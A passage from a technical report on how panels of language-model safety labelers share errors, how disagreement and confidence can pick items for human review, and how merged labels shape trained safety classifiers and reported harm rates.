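The excess for Opus is not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48 to 63 percent). It shared ten wrong answers with Haiku and ten with Sonnet, so between 34 and 45 percent of the answers each pair agreed on were wrong. An answer shared by models from two companies was therefore somewhat more likely to be correct than one from GPT-4.1 alone, but it still needed to be checked.

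All four models missed six of the 46 questions. The answer key may be wrong on some of them, since every model chose D on one question where the key lists B. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and the counts are small.

Self-agreement did help with deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the answers had converged reduced the average number of answers per question from 50 to 20, without changing the share of wrong majorities. Convergence shows that more samples probably won't change the answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

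### Claims that two models both accept

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models are wrong when they agree that a claim is true. They counted a model as accepting a claim if its probability of answering "yes" passed a threshold, and set the thresholds so that models inclined to say yes did not accept too much. On three datasets, covering reading comprehension, inference from sentences and film reviews, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, under 3 percent were false.

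The 37 percent is thus the worst of four results. The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and half of the claims were false by design. A safety panel's rate could be much lower or higher. The wide variation is still relevant to such a panel, since the same models' agreement was nearly reliable on one kind of claim and badly unreliable on another.

Finding these errors normally takes reference labels, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some without labels by looking for contradictions. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error.

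Their example has 100 such pairs. Both models accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10 percent. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. Counting these 6 contradictions requires no labels and proves that the rate of false agreement is at least 6 percent. In the other 4 pairs, the false claim is the only one that both models accept, so without labels these pairs look the same as pairs where the models agree only on the true claim.

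No method that uses only the verdicts can improve on this lower bound, because swapping which claim is true in the 4 remaining pairs would remove the 4 errors without changing any recorded verdict. The share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim is an upper bound, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. For the models' direct answers, the upper bound was typically 71 to 94 percent, while false agreement was between 2 and 33 percent.

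The lower bound catches less of the false agreement between models when the models contradict themselves less often. With the adjusted thresholds, it caught 30 to 78 percent. For two perfectly consistent models, the bound would be zero no matter how many errors they shared. For example, a safety team could ask its labelers separately whether an answer breaks the policy and whether it complies. The three labelers that misread the disclaimer policy would reject one claim and accept the other each time, so the check would miss their shared errors. If both claims in a pair are true, accepting both is correct, but the check would count it as an error.

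Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of both models to find false claims that both models' probes accept. The detector ranks the accepted claims by how likely they are to be false. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one, was 0.82 on held-out claims from the dataset it had trained on. On new datasets the average fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, and for some pairs of models the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than ranking the claims at random.

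The detector gains nothing from using two models. A version that used only the better single model's activations did slightly better, and ordinary truth probes reached 0.90 on the original datasets. Shared errors apparently show no pattern that only a comparison between models can reveal. A developer who has labels from the right domain is probably better off training a more accurate labeler than a detector of false agreement. All of these methods also need access to activations, which companies rarely give for their closed models.

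### Agreement with people

Most of the evidence for trusting panels comes from studies that compare them with human labels, and some of them found close agreement. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that take sound, images and video. Five language models from five companies voted on whether the chatbot had understood the input, whether its response was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Three people labeled 500 of the responses, and the panel's majority matched theirs 92.2 percent of the time on average over the three questions.

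On harm alone, the panel and the people agreed on 89.6 percent of responses, leaving about 52 mismatches in 500. The kappa between them was 0.78, not far below the 0.84 among the people themselves, so some of the mismatches are probably responses on which reasonable people differ.

The study does not report accuracy separately for unanimous and split votes, so it does not show whether agreement makes a label more likely to be correct. Across the benchmark, the five judges were unanimous about harm on 65.8 percent of responses and split three to two on 11.6 percent. Pan and colleagues send the three-to-two splits to people. If the sample had the same mix and the panel was wrong on half of its three-to-two splits, it would have been wrong on about 5 percent of the other responses. That rate would be respectable, but both assumptions are guesses.

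The published precision and accuracy imply that about 43 percent of the sampled responses were harmful, and that the panel had a recall of about 0.89 and a false-positive rate of about 0.10. If the panel had the same recall and false-positive rate on data where 2 percent of responses were harmful, only about 15 percent of its flags would be correct.

### Rankings and single items

Panels of model judges do better at ranking chatbots than at labeling single answers. In *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), three judges and three people rated the harm in text and images from three models. Every judge ranked the models in the same order as the people did. The correlation between a judge's average ratings and the people's was at least 0.949, and averaging the three judges raised it to 0.962. These correlations compare 20 averages, each covering 150 or more outputs, so they are weak evidence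 that the rating of any one output is right.

In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judge models ranked the tested models almost identically. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are the same, was 0.984. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality. That may be true, but the rankings would also be nearly identical if all four judges shared a preference, such as one for longer answers.

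Averages are more reliable than single labels because errors that aren't shared cancel out. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, a single judge's scores correlated with a single person's at about 0.65, and the average of three judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.78. The judges correlated with each other at 0.83.

Shared errors don't cancel, but they can leave a ranking intact. If a share *h* of a chatbot's answers is harmful, a labeler with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* will flag a share

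*f* + *h*(*r* − *f*)

of them. As long as *r* is larger than *f* and both are the same for every chatbot, this share rises with *h*, and a large enough sample puts the chatbots in the right order. With the running example's rates, a labeler flags 6.5 percent of the answers from a chatbot that gives harmful answers 2 percent of the time, and 8 percent from one that does so 4 percent of the time. Both figures are far too high, but the order is correct.

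The ranking can reverse if the labelers' error rates differ between the chatbots. Suppose the safer chatbot often warns people about dangerous doses, and the labelers mistake the warnings for advice and so flag 8 percent of its harmless answers instead of 5 percent. They then flag 9.4 percent of all its answers and rank it as the more harmful chatbot. If every labeler makes this mistake, they will all agree on the wrong ranking.

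Afrasyab's judges also tended to favor replies from their own company's model. The advantage was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5, large enough that a different chatbot seemed least likely to give an overconfident answer when he left out each company's own judge.

The stable ranking that Lee and colleagues found also covers only three models. They publish each judge's results for a dozen others, and the judges sometimes rank those differently. For images made from text prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 26.5 percent of the open model Nexus-GEN's output harmful and 45.4 percent of Google's Gemini 2.5's, which makes Nexus-GEN look much safer. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, the figures were 63.5 and 48.9 percent, so Nexus-GEN came out clearly more dangerous.

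## When disagreement shows which items a person should read

Labels are usually wrong more often when the labelers disagree than when they agree, so a developer who can pay people to read only some of the items will often start with those that split the labelers. Finding these items doesn't require reference labels. Reading them won't expose a mistake that all the labelers made, so this method catches fewer mistakes when the labelers often make the same ones.

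### Scores for disagreement

The split items are those that union flags and intersection does not, so their number is the union count minus the intersection count. To choose which ones to read first, a developer needs a disagreement score, which measures how divided the labelers are on an item.

The simplest score is the minority share, the share of labelers that did not vote for the most common label. Another is vote entropy. If a share *p* of the labelers flags an item, its entropy in bits is

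*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, use Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is the chance that two votes differ if someone draws each at random from all the votes on the item.

| Vote | Minority share | Entropy | Gini impurity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
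| Unanimous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–1 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 4–1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 8–1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5–4 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

For yes-or-no labels, all three scores rank a panel's items in the same order, because each depends only on how close *p* is to one half. A panel of three has only one kind of split, 2–1, so these scores give all its split items the same rank.

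With more than two possible labels, the choice of disagreement score matters. Kohli gave nine models an inference task with three labels. A 7–1–1 vote and a 5–4 vote have almost the same entropy (0.99 bits), but their minority shares are 0.22 and 0.44. The most common label was right on 74 percent of the 27 items with a 7–1–1 vote and 47 percent of the 116 items with a 5–4 vote, so the minority share was the better guide here, though 27 items is a small sample.

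If the labelers return numbers, a developer can measure disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose each labeler rates harm from 0 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counts as a flag. Ratings of 4, 5 and 6 include two flags and one non-flag, but their standard deviation is only 0.8. Ratings of 6, 9 and 10 are all flags, yet their standard deviation is 1.7. A large spread therefore doesn't mean that the yes-or-no label is in doubt.

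### How many mistakes the split items contain

Suppose a developer would otherwise use the labels of A, the more accurate of two labelers. A has the error rate *p*₁, and both labelers are wrong on a share *J* of the items. When A is wrong and B is right, the labels differ and a reviewer can find the mistake. When both are wrong, their yes-or-no labels agree. Reading the split items therefore exposes this share of A's mistakes:

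1 − *J* / *p*₁.

If both labelers have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, reviewing the items on which they disagree exposes a share (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) of each labeler's errors. For two labelers from the running example, this is 80 percent of A's misses and 95 percent of its false alarms if their errors are independent, but only 48 and 57 percent if the correlation is 0.4.

The same reasoning works for a larger panel, with the joint error rate of all the labelers in place of *J* and the error rate of the merging rule, such as majority vote, in place of *p*₁.

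Kohli's nine models gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and that label was right 90.9 percent of the time. On the 681 split items, the majority's label was right 63.1 percent of the time. Unanimity was a good sign, but a much weaker one than it would be for independent labelers, whose unanimous labels would be wrong on only about 0.02 percent of items. Kohli's published accuracy for each kind of vote gives these counts:

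| Votes for the most common label | Items | Majority wrong | Share wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 319 | 29 | 9% |
| 8 | 178 | 38 | 21% |
| 7 | 159 | 56 | 35% |
| 6 | 176 | 68 | 39% |
| 5 or fewer | 168 | 89 | 53% |

Reading every item the labelers disagree on would expose 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes, or 90 percent. But those items make up 68 percent of the dataset, and a random sample of that size would contain about 68 percent of the mistakes. Disagreement offers a larger advantage over random selection when a person reads fewer items. The 168 most divided items are 17 percent of the dataset and contain 32 percent of the mistakes, and the most divided half contains 76 percent.

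The three-way label makes these results somewhat better than they would be for a yes-or-no safety label. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and were divided between the two wrong labels on the other 22, which therefore counted as split. If the models made the same errors with yes-or-no labels, they would be unanimous on all 51, and reading the split items would expose 82 percent of the mistakes instead of 90.

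### Why a shorter queue can be a bad sign

Take 100,000 answers from the running example, 2,000 of them harmful, and suppose that people read every split item and label it correctly.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Split items to read | 14,925 | 8,955 |
| Majority's mistakes among them | 890 | 2,788 |
| Harmful answers that nobody flags | 16 | 137 |
| Harmless answers that all three flag | 12 | 1,249 |

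After the review, 28 wrong labels remain if the errors are independent, and nearly 1,400 if they are correlated. But the figures the safety team can see look better in the correlated case, because the queue is 40 percent shorter and reviewers correct the majority's label on 31 percent of the items they read instead of 6 percent.

A queue can also shrink because the labelers have improved. If their errors were independent and their false-positive rate were 2.8 percent instead of 5, about 9,000 items would again be split, but only about 18 wrong labels would remain. A developer who replaces a labeler and sees fewer splits can't tell from that alone whether the labelers have become more accurate or more alike.

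Disagreement scores also ignore the direction of a split. An item with one flag out of three has the same score as an item with two, but the majority's label is far more likely to be wrong on the item with two flags. With a correlation of 0.4, the 100,000 answers divide up like this:

| Flags | Items | Majority wrong | Share wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 88,509 | 137 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 6,019 | 214 | 4% |
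| 2 | 2,936 | 2,574 | 88% |
| 3 | 2,536 | 1,249 | 49% |

Reading the 8,955 split items exposes 67 percent of the majority's mistakes. The 5,472 items with two or three flags are 39 percent fewer to read and expose 92 percent of the mistakes, but all of those are false alarms. A team that cares mostly about misses should read the items with one flag, which contain 214 of the majority's 351 misses. The exact counts come from the beta-binomial model, but false alarms will usually outnumber misses when harm is this rare.

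### Why labelers disagree

Correcting a split item fixes one label, while finding out why the labelers disagreed may settle many similar items at once. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes. Their examples come from a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in doing the task | Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply | Clearer instructions and quality checks |
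| An unclear policy | Raters disagreed about whether a chatbot may change the subject or has to refuse outright | A rule for this case |
| A contested value | Most college-educated raters marked a reply about tea for a cough as unsafe, while most raters with less education accepted it | A decision about how to treat the different views |

The paracetamol panel shows both a labeler error and an unclear policy. B missed the limit on single doses, while C flags all dosing advice and the others do not. If a reviewer only overrules C on the Tylenol answer, C will flag the next answer of this kind too. A sentence about dosing advice in the policy could settle all such cases.

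A contested case might be an answer that tells a drug user how to lower the risk of an overdose. Some people would call it lifesaving and others encouragement, and reading the answer more carefully won't resolve the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policies and contested values are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

Researchers studied why labelers disagree without asking them for their reasons. They took answers about drugs and weapons that five language models had labeled, listed 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and recorded which ones each answer contained. They then used each labeler's past labels to fit simple rules that predict its flags from those concepts. Comparing two labelers' rules shows which concepts only one of them treats as harmful. As a test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons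 as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules revealed the difference.

For the five language models in the study, the rules predicted 71 to 83 percent of the labels on new answers about drugs and weapons. The rules are too inaccurate to replace a labeler, but they may be accurate enough to sort a long queue into groups with a common cause. Someone still has to read examples from each group to decide whether the cause is a slip, an unclear policy or a contested value.

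Nakamura and colleagues show that people and models tend to disagree about the same texts. The three researchers, who were all doctoral students, labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 language models labeled the same texts using the same written instructions. Each label was a yes or no answer to a question such as whether the text concerned taxes. The models' average Gini impurity, which measures how much their labels disagree, was about 0.08 where the three people agreed and about 0.24 where they split. One dissenter among 13 models gives an impurity of 0.14, and two give 0.26.

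The people's labels were also a less reliable standard on those texts. In the seven studies where the people agreed with one another most, the models matched a given person's label on 89 percent of the texts that the other two people agreed on, but on only 66 percent of the texts that the other two labeled differently. When a model and a reviewer disagree about such a text, the model isn't necessarily wrong.

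Clearer instructions can remove some of this disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to a task that asked whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the three human labelers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. These labelers had written the new instructions and labeled the same texts before, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. The models had no such advantage, and most of the recent ones also agreed more with the people. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions, so a developer who improves the instructions should test each labeler again.

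Labelers also disagree about matters of fact. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers. With the authors' replies as evidence, the models disagreed on 41 percent of the objective claims and 38 percent of the subjective ones. The paper suggests that an objective claim can depend on a single fact in a long document, which one model finds and the other overlooks. A person can resolve such a case by looking up the fact, without changing the policy.

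### Which split items developers send to people

Many developers can't read every split item. Pan and colleagues sent people only the 3–2 votes of their five models, which made up 8.3 to 11.6 percent of the votes, depending on the question. They kept the majority's label for the 4–1 votes, which were about twice as common, at 22.6 percent of the votes on harm.

This saves a lot of reading but may leave many mistakes. Under the beta-binomial model, for five labelers like those in the running example with a correlation of 0.4, half of the majority's mistakes fall in 3–2 votes, about a third in 4–1 votes and the rest in unanimous votes. Instead of giving unread split items the majority's label, however, a developer can leave them out of the training data or give them a third training label.

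Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models read 3,241 programs and judge whether each was correct, without running them. Shu took the reference labels from a full set of software tests. The majority was wrong on 37.9 percent of the 4–3 votes and 17.6 percent of all votes. But only 16 percent of the votes were 4–3, so 370 of the majority's 569 mistakes were on programs with a larger majority.

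The hidden mistakes were also the more serious kind. On votes that were not 4–3, the majority rejected 7.5 percent of the correct programs but accepted 39.1 percent of the faulty ones. Together with the rates for the 4–3 votes, this implies that reading the close votes would expose nearly half of the wrongly rejected programs but less than a quarter of the wrongly accepted ones. If a safety panel behaved the same way, reading only the close votes would find many false alarms but leave most of the misses undetected.

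Shu's main experiment replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. A single changed vote can reverse a 4–3 decision but not a 5–2 one, so the replacement could affect only 4–3 decisions. A human reviewer whose verdict replaces one labeler's vote has the same limitation. To correct a mistake that most of the panel shares, the reviewer has to be able to overrule the panel.

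Using the test result to decide the 4–3 votes raised accuracy from 82.4 to 85.6 percent. Using it for every program, without the panel, gave 87.6 percent. When a check is this easy to run and more accurate than the panel, there is little reason to save it for close votes. But having people read items is expensive enough that a developer usually has to choose which items they read.

In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, people read every accounting pair on which the three models disagreed. The majority label matched the human label on 64 percent of these pairs, close to the 63 percent in Kohli's data. GPT-4.1 labeled 95.5 percent of them "not complied" and matched the human label on only 18 percent. Its bias probably caused many of the disagreements, so a better prompt for GPT-4.1 might have spared people from reading thousands of pairs.

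The human labels were noisy too. Three analysts worked without seeing the models' labels or one another's, and most pairs had only one reader. All three read 161 of the pairs and gave the same label to only 81. Those 161 included most of the hardest pairs, so agreement on the rest may have been better. Still, when the models disagree on an item, one person's label can be another uncertain vote, and a team may get more reliable labels by having several people read each of fewer items.

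Reviewers also need the option of rejecting every label the models proposed. In the study by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, a person resolved each disagreement after seeing both labels in random order, without the models' names. Neither model had chosen the right label, out of four possible ones, in 8 percent of the disagreements when the models judged claims using the authors' replies, and in 10 percent when they used the paper itself. With yes-or-no labels, one of two disagreeing labelers always matches the reference label, but a reviewer may still need to report that the policy doesn't cover the item.

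### Using one model's confidence instead

A developer can also use a single labeler to choose items for review, by picking those on which it is least confident. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested this with six open models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Hu measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to its chosen label.

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half | Share of mistakes in the less confident half |
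|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

For four of the six models, reading the half of the items the model was less confident about would reveal at least three quarters of its mistakes. The half of Kohli's items with the most disagreement contained 76 percent of the mistakes, so one model's confidence can apparently locate mistakes about as well as disagreement among nine models. The tasks and models differ too much to show which method works better. Hu released every model's labels and confidence scores, so someone could compare the two methods on the same safety items.

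Agreement among repeated answers was a poor substitute for these label probabilities. Hu scored each signal by the error rate on the items left unread, averaged over different amounts of human reading. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average error rate was 4.8 percent with label probabilities, 6.7 percent when the model rated its own confidence from 1 to 10, and 11.5 percent with agreement among five sampled answers. Label probabilities worked best for all six models. When a company hides them, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 mini, a developer has to use the model's own confidence ratings or a second labeler.

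Choosing the least confident items for a person to read misses the mistakes that a model makes confidently. The six models averaged 94 percent confidence and 74 percent accuracy. Calibration usually leaves the items in the same order, so it doesn't change which ones a person would read. A second labeler can expose a confident mistake if it labels the item correctly. Labelers can also agree on doubtful items, so a developer could add the unanimous items with the lowest confidence to the queue.

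*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) also relies on one model's confidence. Kohli describes its method as a way to decide when to send an item to a person, with provable guarantees. Such a guarantee generally requires a sample of human labels to measure how often the model is wrong above a given level of confidence. It applies to the accepted items as a group, so it doesn't show that any one label is correct. It may also fail once users begin sending different kinds of requests.

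### Reading a sample of the unanimous items

The only dependable way to learn how many unanimous labels are wrong is to have people read a random sample of the items that received them. Neither the number of split items nor their content reveals this, and detectors that use the models' activations to find false agreement did too poorly on new kinds of claims to replace human readers.

Suppose reviewers read 300 random unanimous items and find no mistakes. If 1 percent of all the unanimous labels were wrong, the chance of such a result would be

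0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The reviewers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 1 percent. In general, the limit after finding no mistakes in *n* items is about 3/*n*. One mistake in 300 raises the limit to 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent.

Nobody checked the unanimous labels in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, though reading 300 of them would have added only about 3 percent to the work of reading the split pairs. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues did have people label 300 of their 800 claims from scratch, and these labels matched the earlier ones on 90.3 percent of the 300. They don't report a separate figure for claims the two models had agreed on, so the check doesn't show how reliable the models' agreement was.

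A safety team should sample unanimous flags and unanimous approvals separately. In the running example with a correlation of 0.4, half of the unanimous flags are wrong, so a sample of 30 would contain about 15 false alarms. If the labelers' errors were independent, the sample would probably contain none. Half a day of reading is therefore enough to discover that the labelers share many false alarms.

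Shared misses are much harder to find. Of the 88,509 answers that nobody flags, 137 are harmful, and a sample of 300 has a 63 percent chance of containing none of them. A limit of 1 percent is of little use because it would allow for 885 harmful answers, when the whole set contains only 2,000. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 unflagged answers without finding a harmful one. At the actual rate in this example, they would find four or five on average.

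The sample has to be random, and reviewers shouldn't know that the labelers agreed, since they might be less willing to contradict a unanimous panel. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reading a random sample before the texts on which models disagree. They use the random sample to find problems in the instructions, including some that may not cause any disagreement. For example, if all three labelers overlook the rule about disclaimers, they won't disagree because of it, but someone who checks a random sample against the policy may notice the mistake.

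## Effects on trained classifiers and on reported harm rates

Developers use most of a panel's labels to train a classifier or calculate a harm rate, without anyone reading them. The merging rule's errors carry over into both the classifier and the harm rate.

### What a classifier learns from merged labels

A classifier trained on a panel's labels learns to predict the panel's label, which isn't always the right one. Suppose first that the panel's errors fall at random within each class, so that a harmless text about painkillers is no more likely to get a wrong flag than a harmless text about cooking. If the merging rule has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, a text whose chance of being harmful is *h* gets the label "harmful" with probability

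*f* + *h*(*r* − *f*).

This probability rises with *h*, so with enough training data the classifier still ranks texts in the right order, but its threshold will be off. A classifier that flags a text when the label "harmful" is more likely than not will flag texts with *h* above (0.5 − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). With the running example's rates and independent errors, this cutoff is 42 percent for union labels, 55 percent for majority labels and 98 percent for intersection labels. A classifier trained on intersection labels would therefore flag only near-certain cases, and one trained on union labels would flag somewhat too much, but moving the threshold fixes both problems.

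Labelers tend to err on recognizable kinds of text, and changing the threshold does not fix that. Labeler C flags every answer that gives dosing advice, so union labels all of them harmful, including the correct ones, and the classifier learns that dosing advice is harmful. If the same number of false alarms occurred at random, about six in seven harmless dosing answers would still have the right label, and the classifier would learn from those. Intersection labels an answer harmful only if B also flags it, and B checks only the total daily dose. Every answer that approves a dangerous single dose within the daily limit is therefore labeled harmless, and the classifier learns that such answers are harmless. Collecting more data reduces the effect of random errors but not of these, because the new examples repeat the same mistakes.

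A developer can also train only on the answers on which all the labelers agree. If the labelers' errors are independent, this keeps about 8,500 of 10,000 answers, and only three have a wrong label. It also discards 96 of the 200 harmful answers (48 percent), compared with 14 percent of the harmless ones. In practice the discarded answers will mostly be borderline ones, which are the most useful for training a classifier. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, half of the remaining "harmful" labels are wrong.

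### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen3Guard, from the developer of the Qwen models, keeps disputed items as a separate class. Its developers started with 1.19 million prompts and answers, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. They split the data in half and trained two models on each half with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned toward "unsafe" and the other toward "safe". Each pair then labeled the other half, and any text on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The developers later used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to clean up the labels.

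It isn't clear which mix produced which model. The developers write that additional safe examples make a model more permissive, but they also say the stricter model got additional safe examples, so one of these statements is probably a mistake.

The finished classifier gives each text one of the three labels, and the user decides how to treat the middle one. In strict mode "controversial" counts as unsafe, which imitates a union of the two models. In loose mode it counts as safe, which imitates their intersection. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

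F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, F1 in percent on five sets of English prompts was:

| Test set | Strict (like union) | Loose (like intersection) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The better mode depends on the policy behind the reference labels. Aegis labels many borderline prompts unsafe, while ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation label them safe. Qwen3Guard's developers suspect that some policies allow a risky request because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others block it before the chatbot answers. That would explain why the modes differ less on chatbots' answers, where the largest gap on the English test sets is 6 points.

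A classifier with only two labels can apply only one policy. A 4-billion-parameter version trained without the third label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With the third label, the loose mode scored 80.9 on ToxicChat and the strict mode scored 90.9 on Aegis.

The 8B version's headline average of 90.0 on seven English prompt sets uses whichever mode scored better on each set, which favors it in the comparison with other classifiers. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older competitor. Having two modes is still useful, because a company that knows its own policy can choose the right one, but most of the 8B version's advantage comes from that choice.

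The third label, "controversial", also can't mark mistakes that both models make. The models learned from the same pool of data, much of which Qwen models had labeled, and differ mainly in strictness. The label therefore shows that a small change in strictness would flip the verdict.

### Five levels from three labelers

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, turned the votes of three labelers into five levels. Their dataset contains 1.5 million judgments of images, users' requests about the images, and chatbots' answers. For requests and answers, the labelers were Qwen3Guard, which uses three labels, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, which answer only safe or unsafe. Their votes can combine in 12 ways. Using data that already had safety labels, Wang and colleagues measured how often items with each combination were unsafe, then grouped combinations with similar rates.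 The lowest and highest levels require a unanimous vote.

| Level | Requests that were unsafe | Answers that were unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| All labelers say safe | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Disputed, leaning safe | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Disputed, leaning unsafe | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| All labelers say unsafe | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Union would give a request with a 21 percent chance of being unsafe the same label as one with a 96 percent chance. The five levels keep that difference, so the classifier can learn from it. When Wang and colleagues compared ways of training on their data, going from two labels to five raised F1 more than any later refinement. On ordinary traffic, where unsafe items are rarer, the percentages in the table would be lower.

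This study also has evidence that some label errors average out. Five people assigned levels to 600 items, a third of them images that two GPT models had labeled. The dataset's own label matched the people's most common choice on 52.5 percent of the items, but the classifier trained on those labels matched it on 59.8 percent. A classifier can be more accurate than the models that labeled its training data where their mistakes are erratic, but probably not where they all make the same mistake. A test labeled by the same panel wouldn't reveal those shared mistakes. On such a test, the largest version of the classifier had an F1 of 95.4 for requests and 93.2 for answers, but it averaged 79.7 on seven outside tests that combine images and text. Differences in policy surely explain part of that drop too.

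### Training with and without a consensus filter

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether discarding disputed items helps. They wanted to replace slow language-model labelers with small classifiers of 150 and 400 million parameters. Seven labelers judged 563,000 answers that 16 chatbots had given to harmful and harmless prompts, many of them disguised as attacks. Agreement among the seven was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.23. Two labelers that used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions had a kappa of 0.03. Two others that used models from different companies reached 0.67, so the instructions seem to have mattered more than the model here.

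The filter kept answers that no labeler flagged and answers that at least five of the seven did. It removed 45 percent of the data and raised kappa to 0.81, which is no surprise for a filter that selects for agreement. Jeon and colleagues then trained each classifier twice:

| Classifier | Training data | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 million | Filtered | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.984 |
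| 400 million | All | 0.851 | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.993 |
| 150 million | Filtered | 0.853 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.978 |
| 150 million | All | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.988 |

The filter raised F1 by 5 points at both sizes. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was slightly higher without the filter. The classifiers trained on all the data separated harmful from harmless answers at least as well, and had lower F1 because their thresholds were too high for this test. Lowering the threshold would probably have closed most of the gap, so the experiment is weak evidence for filtering.

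These scores also couldn't show the main drawback of filtering, because they come from test answers on which the labelers largely agreed. Borderline answers were missing from both the test and the filtered training data. The labelers agreed least (a kappa of 0.10) on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, so the filter probably removed a large share of the answers to those attacks. On a full test set that included disputed answers, the smaller classifier's F1 was only 0.547. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difference more to noisy labels than to the classifiers, but disputed answers are also harder to classify.

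### Borderline prompts relabeled by people

A developer can pay people to label borderline items instead of discarding them. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, did this with prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. They trained a group of classifiers on part of the dataset, then picked 1,275 other prompts that the group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of being harmful. About 70 percent of these were adversarial, meaning the writer had tried to disguise the request.

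The new labels matched the original ones on 72 percent of the prompts, and most mismatches were on the adversarial prompts. The kappa between two people was 0.55, which corresponds to about 78 percent agreement if half of the prompts are harmful, so the original labels matched a person almost as often as another person did. Much of the apparent label noise on prompts like these is therefore disagreement about which prompts count as harmful, and the 28 percent of labels that didn't match should not all be counted as errors in the original labels.

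The borderline prompts were nonetheless good training material. Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 0.749 on five outside test sets without extra training, and 0.792 after training on the 1,275 prompts. The best version reached 0.836, while the best dedicated safety classifier in the comparison reached 0.809, even though the dedicated classifiers had far more training data. The improvement can't all be attributed to the labels, because annotators also described what each user was trying to achieve, and the best version used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for getting this right. Ferrao and colleagues didn't train on the same prompts with the prompts' original labels, which would have isolated the value of relabeling.

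### Correcting a reported harm rate

In the running example 2 percent of answers are harmful, and the three rules report:

| Rule | Reported rate, independent errors | Reported rate, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Union | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Majority | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Intersection | 1.0% | 2.5% |

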